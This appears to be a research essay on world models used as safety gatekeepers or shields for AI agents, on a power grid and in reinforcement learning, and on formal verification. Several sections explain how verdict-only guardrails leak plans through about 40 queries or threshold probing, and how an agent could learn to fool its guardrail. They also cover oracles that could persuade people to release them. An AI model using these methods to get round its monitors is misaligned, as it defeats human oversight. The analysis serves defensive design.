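*WorldArena* (2026) found much the same mismatch. The commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest on appearance but showed limited improvement on robot-specific measures. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that tests of single video clips can miss the problem because small errors accumulate once an agent acts repeatedly on the futures a model generates.

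An agent's planning ability depends partly on how many predictions it can get, as well as on how good each one is. With the same small model, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues raised success on the hidden-object task from 53 to 61 per cent by increasing the average number of simulations per attempt from 3 to 11.

More searching also makes a planner more likely to favour plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 10 points, and the model's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will typically have an estimated value of about 13.2, but its true value is still 10.

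Hafner and colleagues took precautions against a similar problem in Dreamer 4. They used recordings of players completing relevant tasks to train its choice of actions, but used an ordinary sample of play to train its forecasts, so that the forecasts wouldn't be biased toward success. They also designed the network so that the agent's current task could affect the forecasts only through its actions. Both precautions would make sense for a gatekeeper's model.

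*Dual-Frontier* proves that no general measure of accuracy can settle whether to trust a model's advice. As in the earlier example of a line's 50 MW limit, a small error can reverse a decision while a larger one does no harm. A model might always predict that line 2 will fail when line 3 does. If the lines are identical, it still gives the right load on the remaining lines and the right chance of a blackout, but a repair crew relying on it would go to the wrong line. Changing the goal can therefore turn a harmless error into a serious one, so a model's accuracy for one purpose is weak evidence of its accuracy for another.

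Zhu and colleagues also propose a rule for when an agent should follow its world model:

predicted gain − possible model error − possible estimation error > 0

If the model predicts that a change of plan will gain 5 points, and the possible errors are 3 and 1, the agent makes the change. If the possible model error is 4.5, it keeps its original plan. The researchers tested the rule on small language models that had to call software tools correctly. After the agent chose an action, Qwen-AgentWorld suggested revisions and predicted their consequences. For one of the agents, Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were:

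| Benchmark | Agent alone | Always follows the world model | Follows it only when the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 69% | 23% | 78% |
| API-Bank | 65% | 67% | 99% |
| NexusRaven | 56% | 63% | 98% |

On BFCL v4, the agent's success rate fell by two thirds when it always trusted the world model. Following the model only when it was confident still left success at 35 per cent. With the rule, the agent averaged 92 per cent across the three benchmarks, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model. The forecasts were the same in each case, so the agent's results changed because of how well it could tell which ones to rely on.

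Research on reliability may not be purely protective. Zhu and colleagues' rule is a kind of gatekeeper, since it blocks actions that the evidence doesn't support, but it also turned a harmful adviser into a very useful one. Accurate estimates of a model's errors would help an agent pursue a harmful goal just as well as they would help a gatekeeper.

The paper also reports that when an agent's plan fails, records of what it did may not show whether the model or the agent's way of choosing was at fault, because the answer can depend on actions the agent never tried. In simulated environments, attempts to identify the cause from such records were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Targeted tests of the untried actions raised this to 100 per cent. To run such tests after a real accident, such as a blackout, investigators would need a trustworthy simulator.

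### Accuracy for planning and accuracy for checking

A planner mainly needs the model to rank the best few options correctly, but a gatekeeper needs the actual probability because it has to compare one plan with a fixed limit. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a world model that predicts how often robot policies will succeed, and its results show how a model can be better at ranking than at estimating probabilities. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real results, where 1 would be perfect, but the model overestimated how often bad policies succeed. According to the line fitted to the results, it would predict a 19 per cent success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

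The researchers had already reduced this optimism by adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data. Without those recordings, the same policy would have appeared to succeed 26 per cent of the time, but the correlation would still have been 0.93. The failure data substantially improved the estimates for bad policies but barely changed the ranking. The study is small, with only 12 combinations, but it suggests that this kind of work improves checking more than planning.

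The difference between the two uses is even clearer for rare events. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent with a limited goal depth, or one that sometimes fails, need not learn about unlikely transitions. If a blackout has a probability of one in a thousand, and an agent has δ = 0.1 and n = 101, Theorem 1 allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could be competent at goals with 101 steps even if its choices implied that the blackout never happens. For the theorem to guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, n would have to be almost 9,000. A gatekeeper with a limit of one in a million could not rely on a model recovered from such an agent.

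Planning and gatekeeping also differ in which states the model has to cover. An operator's planner can stay in familiar conditions and correct small mistakes as it goes. A gatekeeper has to judge whatever plan an agent proposes, including plans that look safe only because a search has found a flaw in the model. If the action is irreversible, the gatekeeper has to judge it correctly the first time.

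A world model can be good enough for planning but too poor for checking plans. The reverse is much less likely, because anyone who can check arbitrary plans accurately can propose many plans, check them all and keep the one that best serves their goal. A funder therefore can't count on a checking model being useless for planning, but can influence where the next improvement goes.

| Improvement to the model | Effect on planning | Effect on checking |
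|---|---|---|
| Faster predictions | Large, because the agent can compare more plans | Small, unless decisions are urgent |
| More realistic images | Often small | Small |
| Better response to actions | Large | Large |
| More data on failures | Small for ordinary goals | Large |
| Better estimates of its own errors | Large | Large |

The entry for failure data has an important qualification, which is that some failures are what an attacker wants to cause. Recordings of a robot dropping a cup are of little use to anyone planning an attack, but a model that accurately predicts rare blackouts is the one a saboteur would most like to have. A grid's gatekeeper also needs that model most.

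Predictive power alone is therefore a weak criterion for a funder. A more informative test would give each new version of a model to a standard planner and a standard gatekeeper. If the planner's success rate rises from 60 to 61 per cent while the share of harmful plans that the gatekeeper misses falls from 10 to 4 per cent, the improvement helps checking more than planning. The test should also give the planner harmful goals, because an improvement that looks defensive when the goal is to keep the power on may not look defensive when the goal is to cut it off.

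## Whether showing only verdicts keeps the capability contained

A developer might try to stop callers from using a gatekeeper as a planner by offering verdict-only access. Callers submit a plan, and the gatekeeper answers "allow" or "block" without showing them the world model or its predictions. Each answer contains little information, but a caller who is allowed to ask the right questions needs surprisingly few answers to use the gatekeeper as a planner.

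### From proposal to verdict

Suppose an AI agent controls the four-line network. One line is already out of service and the other three carry 40 MW each. The agent proposes to open another switch. The gatekeeper passes the present state and the proposed action to its world model, which predicts two lines at 60 MW, over their 50 MW limit, and then a blackout. The gatekeeper compares this prediction with the safety specification's one-in-a-million limit on blackouts. The verdict is "block", and a backup policy takes over, which here might leave every switch as it is.

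Most actions are harder to judge, because their risk depends on what the agent does next. Researchers have worked on this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They call a gatekeeper that checks each action a shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

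risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and R(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a state where the agent can avoid all harm, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to one where even the safest policy has a 2 per cent chance of harm. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent. A shield with a threshold of 1 per cent allows the action, and one with a threshold of 0.1 per cent blocks it.

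To calculate R, the shield has to work out the safest course from every state, so it already contains a planner whose goal is to avoid harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, and possibly none will flow out, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank isn't full at that point, but it could be before the valve can close.

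Designers also have to choose the backup action. According to Pranger and Könighofer, it can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action the agent rates highest. If every action exceeds the threshold, their shield uses the least risky one.

### Checking a whole policy or each action

A gatekeeper can check an agent's whole policy once, before anyone uses it, or check each action as the agent proposes it. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA focused on the first approach. He objected that ordinary safety tests put a finite list of questions to a model and give little confidence about how it would answer others. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every starting condition in an infinite family.

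Checking each action is easier in one respect, because the shield needs to judge only the state the agent has reached. But permitted risks can accumulate, as they can under Scientist AI's guardrail. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that may take a risky action at each of four steps, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time. The specification limits the total risk to 10 per cent. The shield allows the action at every step, because the agent could stay within the limit by acting safely from then on. An agent that takes it all four times has a 34 per cent chance of disaster. A check on the whole policy would catch this, because it would evaluate what the agent will do at every step.

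The two approaches also give callers different amounts of information. A developer who submits a whole policy gets one verdict and may need a new training run before submitting another, while a caller who submits single actions can get thousands of verdicts in a minute.

### What a shield costs and what it gives the agent

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested shields whose world models improved during training. Each shield started with a list of the states that could follow each action, but not their probabilities. It estimated these from the agent's experience and updated them after every 1,000 attempts at the task. The default shield allowed an action if the agent could then keep the estimated risk over the next 100 steps to 5 per cent or less.

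In one simulated environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can end in an accident. In another, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows averages over 100 training runs.

| Environment | Shield | Unsafe attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
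| Two roads | None | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| Two roads | Looks 75 steps ahead | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| Two roads | Looks 100 steps ahead | 0.0% | 5.12 |
| Gravity well | None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Gravity well | Looks 6 steps ahead | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| Gravity well | Looks 100 steps ahead | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| Gravity well | Looks 200 steps ahead | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On the two roads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield, but one that looked 100 steps ahead prevented every accident. Near the gravity well, each extra margin of safety reduced the agent's reward, and at 200 steps the agent earned almost none.

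The researchers also gave a shield the true probabilities for the gravity well. With that shield, 4.5 per cent of attempts were unsafe, about the same as before, but the reward rose from 8.27 to 19.86. The agent never received the probabilities, but it benefited because the shield could better identify which bold moves were safe and so blocked fewer of them. Improving a gatekeeper's world model can therefore make an agent more effective even if the agent receives only the gatekeeper's verdicts.

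Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its world model. In a third environment, where another aircraft changed height at random, the default shield of Brorholt and colleagues still left 8.3 per cent of flights unsafe. Its estimates improved most slowly there because the other aircraft's behaviour took more data to learn. Models of computer systems can be far less reliable. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues reported in *False Prophets* (July 2026) that text-based world models used as action checkers failed in up to 95 per cent of test cases.

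### How many questions it takes to find a plan

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers were equally likely. If the gatekeeper blocks a fraction p of the plans it sees, the average information in a verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 1 per cent, H is about 0.08 bits. This makes verdict-only access look very safe.

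Suppose a caller wants a 10-step plan, with 4 possible actions at each step. Only one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans reaches the caller's goal. If the gatekeeper reveals only whether a complete plan works, the caller may have to try every plan.

Now suppose the caller may submit a partial plan and ask whether the goal is still reachable. He asks about each of the four possible first actions until he gets a "yes", keeps that action, and does the same for each later step. After 10 steps he has the plan and has asked at most 4 × 10 = 40 questions.

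| What the caller may ask | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| Does this complete plan reach the goal? | 1,048,576 |
| Is the goal still reachable after this partial plan? | 40 |
| The same, inferring the fourth answer when the first three are "no" | 30 |
| Is the goal still reachable if the next action is one of these two? | 20 |

The minimum is 20 questions, because singling out one plan among 1,048,576 takes exactly 20 bits and each answer in the table gives at most one. Asking about partial plans helps because each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possibilities, while a "no" to a complete plan rules out only that plan. The gap widens quickly with plan length. For 20 steps, asking about complete plans could take more than a trillion questions, while asking about partial plans would take at most 80.

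The example exaggerates the difficulty of guessing complete plans, since many goals can be reached in more than one way. If one plan in 1,000 works, a caller who tries plans at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average. Showing only verdicts on complete plans therefore protects rare, intricate plans much better than common ones.

### Who sets the specification

The 40-question method needs a gatekeeper that answers questions about the caller's own goal. A caller who can write the specification can easily get one by defining "harm" as any state from which the goal is unreachable. "Allow" then means that the goal is still reachable. Könighofer and colleagues describe a legitimate version, in which a shield stops a delivery drone from draining its battery before it arrives. They note that, under certain assumptions, blocking every state from which success is impossible ensures that the agent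 eventually succeeds. Such a shield can guide the agent to its destination without recommending a route.

The operator of the gatekeeper can prevent this by keeping the specification fixed. That works well against a caller whose goal is unrelated to the specification. If it covers only blackouts, the verdicts won't help anyone plan a bank robbery. But a saboteur wants exactly the plans that a rule against blackouts would block, so every "block" verdict means he has found one.

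How much a saboteur can learn from a partial plan depends on how the blocking rule accounts for what could happen next. An ordinary shield blocks an action only when even the safest continuation is too risky. Until he reaches that point, it returns "allow" and gives him no sign that he is getting closer. A more cautious gatekeeper might block any action after which a blackout becomes possible. If it also judges hypothetical plans that continue past the first block, he can learn from its verdicts whether a blackout is possible after each step. The extra caution makes accidents less likely, but it can also make the verdicts more useful for sabotage.

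The caller should not control the threshold either. Suppose he can ask whether the risk of a plan is above 50 per cent, then above 25 or 75 per cent, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 10 verdicts give him the model's predicted probability to within a tenth of a percentage point, even though the gatekeeper never shows him a number.

### Backups, lists and limits on queries

The backup action can reveal more than the verdict. If a gatekeeper replaces each blocked action with the safest of four alternatives, a caller who sees the replacement gets a recommendation carrying up to 2 bits of information. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that, when it predicts danger within a set number of steps, simulates what could follow and carries out the best action it finds. An agent could get good plans from this shield by repeatedly proposing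 dangerous actions. A fixed backup, such as "leave every switch as it is", adds no information to the verdict.

Some shields send the agent a list of all the permitted actions before it chooses, which amounts to a verdict on each action. Pranger and Könighofer describe software in which the shield calculates the risk of every action in every state in advance and stores the results in a table. If a company installed the whole table on a customer's computer, the customer would have the predictions even if the interface displayed only verdicts.

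Limits on the number of queries help most when the caller has no shortcut. If the gatekeeper accepted only one query a minute, the saboteur's 17-minute search of every pair of switches on a 1,000-line network would take almost two years. A controller that acts once a minute would be unaffected. But the limit would delay a saboteur using the 40-question method by only 40 minutes. He could also open several accounts, or save the verdicts and use them to train an imitation of the gatekeeper, which he could query as often as he liked.

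A stronger restriction is to give verdicts only on the action an agent is about to take from the network's present state. A caller who wanted to know what an action would lead to would have to carry it out, and every blocked attempt would leave a record for the operator to investigate. This would inconvenience honest engineers, who often need to consider hypothetical actions before a storm or a repair. The operator could let them do so through a separate service with identity checks, rather than accept hypothetical queries from everyone through the controller's interface.

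### Lessons from AI oracles

Safety researchers studied restricting an AI's answers well before current world models existed. They used the term "oracle" for an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that has the goal of escaping and could use its answers to persuade people to release it. The paper is more concerned with danger from the system than from the caller, but the limits it proposes are relevant to both.

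Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth" oracle may choose only from a short list of answers, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". It must also seek only the reward for its next answer, because an oracle with longer-term aims could give a series of individually harmless answers that together formed a dangerous message. The same reasoning applies to several oracles. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can verify the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message. Limiting each answer doesn't limit what a series of answers can convey, which is also why a caller can extract a plan from 40 harmless-looking verdicts.

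The second design, the "counterfactual" oracle, removes the reward for influencing people. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the oracle automatically. When people do see the answer, the oracle gets no reward at all. In symbols,

reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the true value, and S is a score that is highest on average when the answer is the expected value of F. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

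They tested this on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a company would make a profit of 6 without a public forecast, then with one it makes 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The trained oracle predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8. The public forecast is therefore wrong, which is the drawback of the design. An oracle with the goal of making its public forecasts come true would predict 10.5, and the company would then make exactly that.

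A gatekeeper for dangerous actions could not easily learn this way. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, someone would have to open a switch to score a prediction that opening it would black out a city. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the simulated world the system uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers from people, but makes the result depend on that simulated world. LawZero also tries to remove the same incentive, by requiring that training ignore the consequences of a prediction.

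### Asking an honest predictor what to do

None of these designs stops people from acting on the answers, and some researchers now intend to build agents this way. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, Bengio explained how he would turn Scientist AI's Predictor into an agent. Software would ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then favour the actions with the best chances. In its simplest form, the rule is

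a* = argmax P(user's goal and safety goal | s, a)

With 4 actions and 10 steps, software that followed this rule would again need answers to 40 questions. The answers would be probabilities instead of verdicts, so the software could also choose well when no plan was certain to work. The questions would have to specify the agent's later actions, because the best first action depends on them. This would complicate the program but would hardly prevent a programmer from writing it.

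The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled an old criticism of the plan that the oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent in this way. Bengio agreed that he would do something very similar. He acknowledged that his earlier presentations had emphasized predictors without goals, while businesses want agents with goals. He now claims that the resulting agent can keep the Predictor's safety properties.

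The main danger he sees is an agent that learns to fool its guardrail. No neural network is perfect, so a clever agent trained separately could search for situations in which the guardrail wrongly predicts that a harmful action is safe, perhaps by learning from a record of earlier rejections. This is the usual tendency of planners to exploit a model's errors, applied to the guardrail.

Bengio's first reply is that the guardrail should estimate how reliable its answer to a question is, and reject the question if the answer is unreliable. He had outlined part of this idea in a talk the year before. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a system that classifies statements as true, false or unknown. It can do this for uncertain events if the statement is about a probability, such as "the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95". He expects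 that, with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be trustworthy, although it may sometimes answer "unknown" when it has learned enough to answer true or false. When the answer is "unknown", the safe response is not to act.

A gatekeeper built this way should probably return "block" to callers for both "harmful" and "unknown". If it distinguished them, an attacker would learn which cases the gatekeeper can't judge, and could look for mistakes near those cases.

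Bengio's second reply is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one neural network, in which the policy part would estimate which actions to take and the guardrail part would estimate the harm. The developers could then keep the policy from optimizing hard in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. He calls it "hopeless" to rely instead on a guardrail facing an opponent that someone else has trained to defeat it.

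Joint training is a reasonable answer to the danger of an agent exploiting its own guardrail, but it makes the two less independent because they are parts of one network. Bengio agreed completely with Wiblin's suggestion that a guardrail built differently from the agent would be valuable as an independent judge. If the shared network has a blind spot about flattery, the policy may propose flattery and the guardrail may approve it, even if neither part is deceptive. The guardrail's uncertainty estimate helps only if it reflects the blind spot. LawZero's theorem does not extend to the agent, so the case for the agent still rests on Bengio's expectation that similar mathematics will apply.

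Bengio's answer also does not rebut the critics' point about misuse. Joint training protects people from the agent that the developers build, but someone else who could ask the Predictor unlimited questions could build a different agent around it, with a different goal and no guardrail. Limits on access would be what stops that person, so an organization that builds an honest predictor needs them even if Bengio is right about its honesty.

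### What an agent learns from its verifier

A gatekeeper used during training can improve the agent by filtering its actions, so the agent spends less of its training on disasters and more on useful experience. It can also help by supplying counterexamples, which show the developers exactly how a policy fails.

There is fairly strong evidence that filtering helps on small tasks. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank experiment, agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. A simulated car with a shield learned to drive round a block faster and never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. Könighofer and colleagues report that a drone learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time when a shield kept it away from a second, hostile drone.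 In a grid game tested by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent without a shield never learned to evade its opponent reliably, while an agent with one could concentrate on reaching the goal.

A shield can sometimes slow learning, though, by keeping the agent away from experiences that would have taught it something general. Brorholt and colleagues let their agents ignore the shield for one action in 20, chosen at random. When they allowed only approved actions, the agents missed better routes in two of the five environments. Some of the knowledge built into the agents and the shields therefore came from breaking the shield's rules, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real power network.

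Counterexamples give the developer much more information than verdicts. If a verifier rejects a policy and identifies the one sequence, out of 1,048,576, that leads to a blackout, it supplies 20 bits instead of one. The developer can train the agent on that sequence, submit the new policy, and repeat until the verifier finds no more failures, making the agent more reliable each time. But the counterexample also shows how to cause the failure, as with the proof tools that ARIA planned.

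The task partly determines whether all this counts as a safety gain or a capability gain. If accidents also stop the agent from reaching its goal, as they do for the delivery drone, the same training makes it safer and more capable. But where dangerous behavior earns more reward, as it did near the gravity well, the shield reduces the agent's reward in making it safer.

Whether the capability stays contained also depends on what remains when someone removes the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent after the shield replaces one of its actions. The trainer can penalize the agent for proposing the blocked action, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the agent will never propose it again. Or the trainer can give the agent the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because the shield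 always corrects them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Someone who copied only the agent's policy could get most of the capability and little of the protection, because the policy contains the agent's skill at the task but much of its safety may depend on the shield.

Developers should test an agent in a simulator with its gatekeeper switched off before calling the training a safety gain. If the agent completes more tasks than one trained without a gatekeeper but causes just as many accidents, training with the gatekeeper has mainly made it more capable.

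An attacker who could use the verifier with his own specification, such as "never do anything that alerts the operator", would get the same faster training and counterexamples as an honest developer, and his agent would become harder to catch. An organization that offers a verifier to outside developers could reduce this danger by fixing the specification and returning only verdicts. Honest developers would then have to find out why their agents had failed without the help of counterexamples.

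## Whether auditable models favour defence more than black-box models

A developer can choose what kind of world model to build, as well as restrict what callers can see. People can test a black-box model, usually a neural network, but they can't readily read the reasons for its predictions. An auditable model consists of equations, rules or code that people can inspect and software can reason about. Funders could therefore judge a project as more defensive the more it adds to what people can check and the less it adds to raw predictive power.

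The test is attractive because attackers and defenders need different things from a model. A saboteur needs only one sequence of switches that blacks out the city, and he can try several, so a neural network that is usually right is good enough. The operators need to know that no sequence causes a blackout, and they can't establish this by testing a neural network on examples. With equations, software can sometimes rule out a blackout for every sequence at once. Replacing the neural network with equally accurate equations therefore seems to help the operators without changing what the saboteur can do.

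### Grades of world model and verification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the three-part framework, grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Example on the electricity network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | A controller that imitates operators' past decisions |
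| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | A neural network that predicts which lines will fail |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against experts' own models | A system that proposes explanations of past blackouts |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations and failure rates that engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow soundly from physical laws | A network model derived from the laws of electromagnetism |
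| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world | A proof that the controller's code never sends the command "open switch 2" |

The lowest and highest levels both lack a world model. At Level 0, nobody has stated what the controller assumes about the network. The Level 5 guarantee covers only the program's output, so it needs no assumptions about the network but can't rule out a blackout.

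The grades don't measure accuracy. An audited model at Level 3 can make worse predictions than a neural network at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may sometimes have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. They consider hand-written models feasible for aircraft controllers but perhaps not for an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a program in those cases.

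Dalrymple and colleagues rate verification on a scale from 0 to 10. At Level 1, testers try whatever cases they think of. The middle levels add standard tests, random variation and automated searches for failures. At Level 8, testers also state how much the search has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least Level 8.

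Suppose opening one pair of switches on a 1,000-line network, in either order, causes a blackout. A tester who tries 1,000 of the 999,000 ordered pairs at random has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it. A computer could check every pair, but there are almost 10³⁰ ordered ways to open ten switches, so covering them all would require a proof that deals with many sequences at once.

### A proof certificate for a water tank

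The 100-litre tank from the shielding experiments is small enough to show how such a proof works. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second. Suppose each opening lasts exactly three seconds, the tank starts no more than half full, and the controller opens the valve only when the tank holds 93 litres or less. The engineer wants to prove that the water never reaches 100 litres.

She can do this with a barrier certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Let x be the number of litres in the tank and k the number of seconds for which the valve must still stay open. One function that works is

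B(x, k) = x + 2k − 99

*Control Closure Certificates* (2025) gives three conditions for such a function:

1. B is at most 0 in every starting state.
2. B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B is at most 0, some available action keeps it there at the next step.

At the start, x is at most 50 and k is 0, so B is at most −49. At the brim, x is at least 100, so B is at least 1. While the valve is shut, the level can't rise. When the valve opens, k jumps to 3, but x is at most 93, so B is at most 93 + 6 − 99 = 0. Each second the valve stays open, x rises by at most 2 and 2k falls by 2, so B can't rise. The controller therefore satisfies the third condition, and the tank never overflows.

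Finding a suitable function is usually harder than checking it. The simpler function x − 99 fails because it classifies a tank with 98 litres and a newly opened valve as safe. For a level that changes continuously, *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) replaces the third condition with a requirement that B be falling wherever it equals 0. The checking program can be short. Dalrymple and colleagues put its length at a few hundred lines of code for formal proofs in general. An engineer who trusts those lines doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

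She does have to trust the model. If a new pump can deliver 2.5 litres a second, an opening at 93 litres takes the level to 100.5, and the tank overflows. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the guarantee is lost because one of the assumptions is now false. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this distinction between a failed proof and a lost guarantee. It also requires the assumptions to be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. For example, the assumption that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority contradicts the assumption that the agent can remove every means of revoking it.

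The engineer also has to trust the specification. A controller that never opened the valve would satisfy this specification, even if a power station depended on the tank for cooling water. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, finds that small, stable requirements such as speed limits are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user wants and what a program does, and expects AI-written code to widen it.

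One remedy is to state what a check leaves out. In a case from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), an AI system writes a program that draws a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. Software checks the measurable geometry, and engineers separately judge whether the part is adequate.

### What attackers could do to verified software

The best evidence that checking protects real systems comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. It included the helicopter tests that ARIA cites. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional attackers tested vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software.

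| Test | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, the source code, documents and unrestricted access | They found serious flaws in every vehicle and could take over a quadcopter in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Six weeks, the source code and documents; remote attacks only | They could not break in |
| Later quadcopter and an optionally piloted helicopter | The same, plus full administrator rights over one section of the onboard computer | They could not leave that section or disrupt the vehicles |

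The researchers proved that the rebuilt quadcopter's software would never misuse its memory in the ways attackers commonly exploit, and that it would drop any message without valid credentials. In the last test, the attackers started inside a section that ran Linux and the camera software. They destroyed the camera software during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The sections were separated by seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, whose proof runs to about 480,000 lines.

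Knowing the source code didn't help the attackers, which strongly supports the auditability test. The defenders could publish everything they had checked without revealing a way to break in. But the software would protect a hostile drone just as well. The tests also don't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers had redesigned the software too, and the original quadcopter had no security.

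The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Fisher and colleagues give another example, CompCert, a verified compiler that translates programs into machine instructions. A researcher who tested many compilers found 325 bugs. The ones in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. The verified part had none of the kind of bug he found in the corresponding part of every other compiler. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cites a broader 2017 study that also traced failures of verified systems to their specifications and to unverified components.

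Newer work extends this protection to AI agents and reduces the human work it requires. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), running each agent and tool in its own seL4 compartment cut the share of successful attacks on a benchmark from 48 to 7 per cent. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, with 1.6 million lines of machine-checked proof. People don't have to read most of these lines, because the checker rejects the proof of the overall theorem if two agents write conflicting specifications.

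However, HACMS provides little evidence about world models. Most of its proofs were close to Level 5, because they concerned memory and messages inside a computer. The nearest thing to a gatekeeper was a geofence added in the final phase, which kept the helicopter inside its permitted area even after a simulated insider had loaded malicious software. Enforcing the geofence required the helicopter's position, but no predictions of what people on the ground would do.

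### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wrote that the two most substantive critiques she knew of were by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that physical and social systems are too complex to turn into symbols accurately. Engineers used formal verification on the landing computer of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. They could rule out errors in the computer's internal design, but they couldn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, a verifier would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, but one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life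 of one unusually simple cell. An inspector would also have to establish that the machine in front of her matches the one in the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

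Some of the disagreement is about what the framework promises. Dickson took its supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should do so in reality with probability at least

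(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of completing a 1,000-step run without an error is only about 90 per cent. Keeping the chance of any error in that run within one in a million would require an error rate of about one in a billion per step. Confirming such a low rate by testing would take billions of trials without an error. Including uncertainty makes the guarantee more accurate, but can also make it too weak to use.

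Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This does not convincingly answer Dickson, because a model good enough for making plans can still be too poor for checking them.

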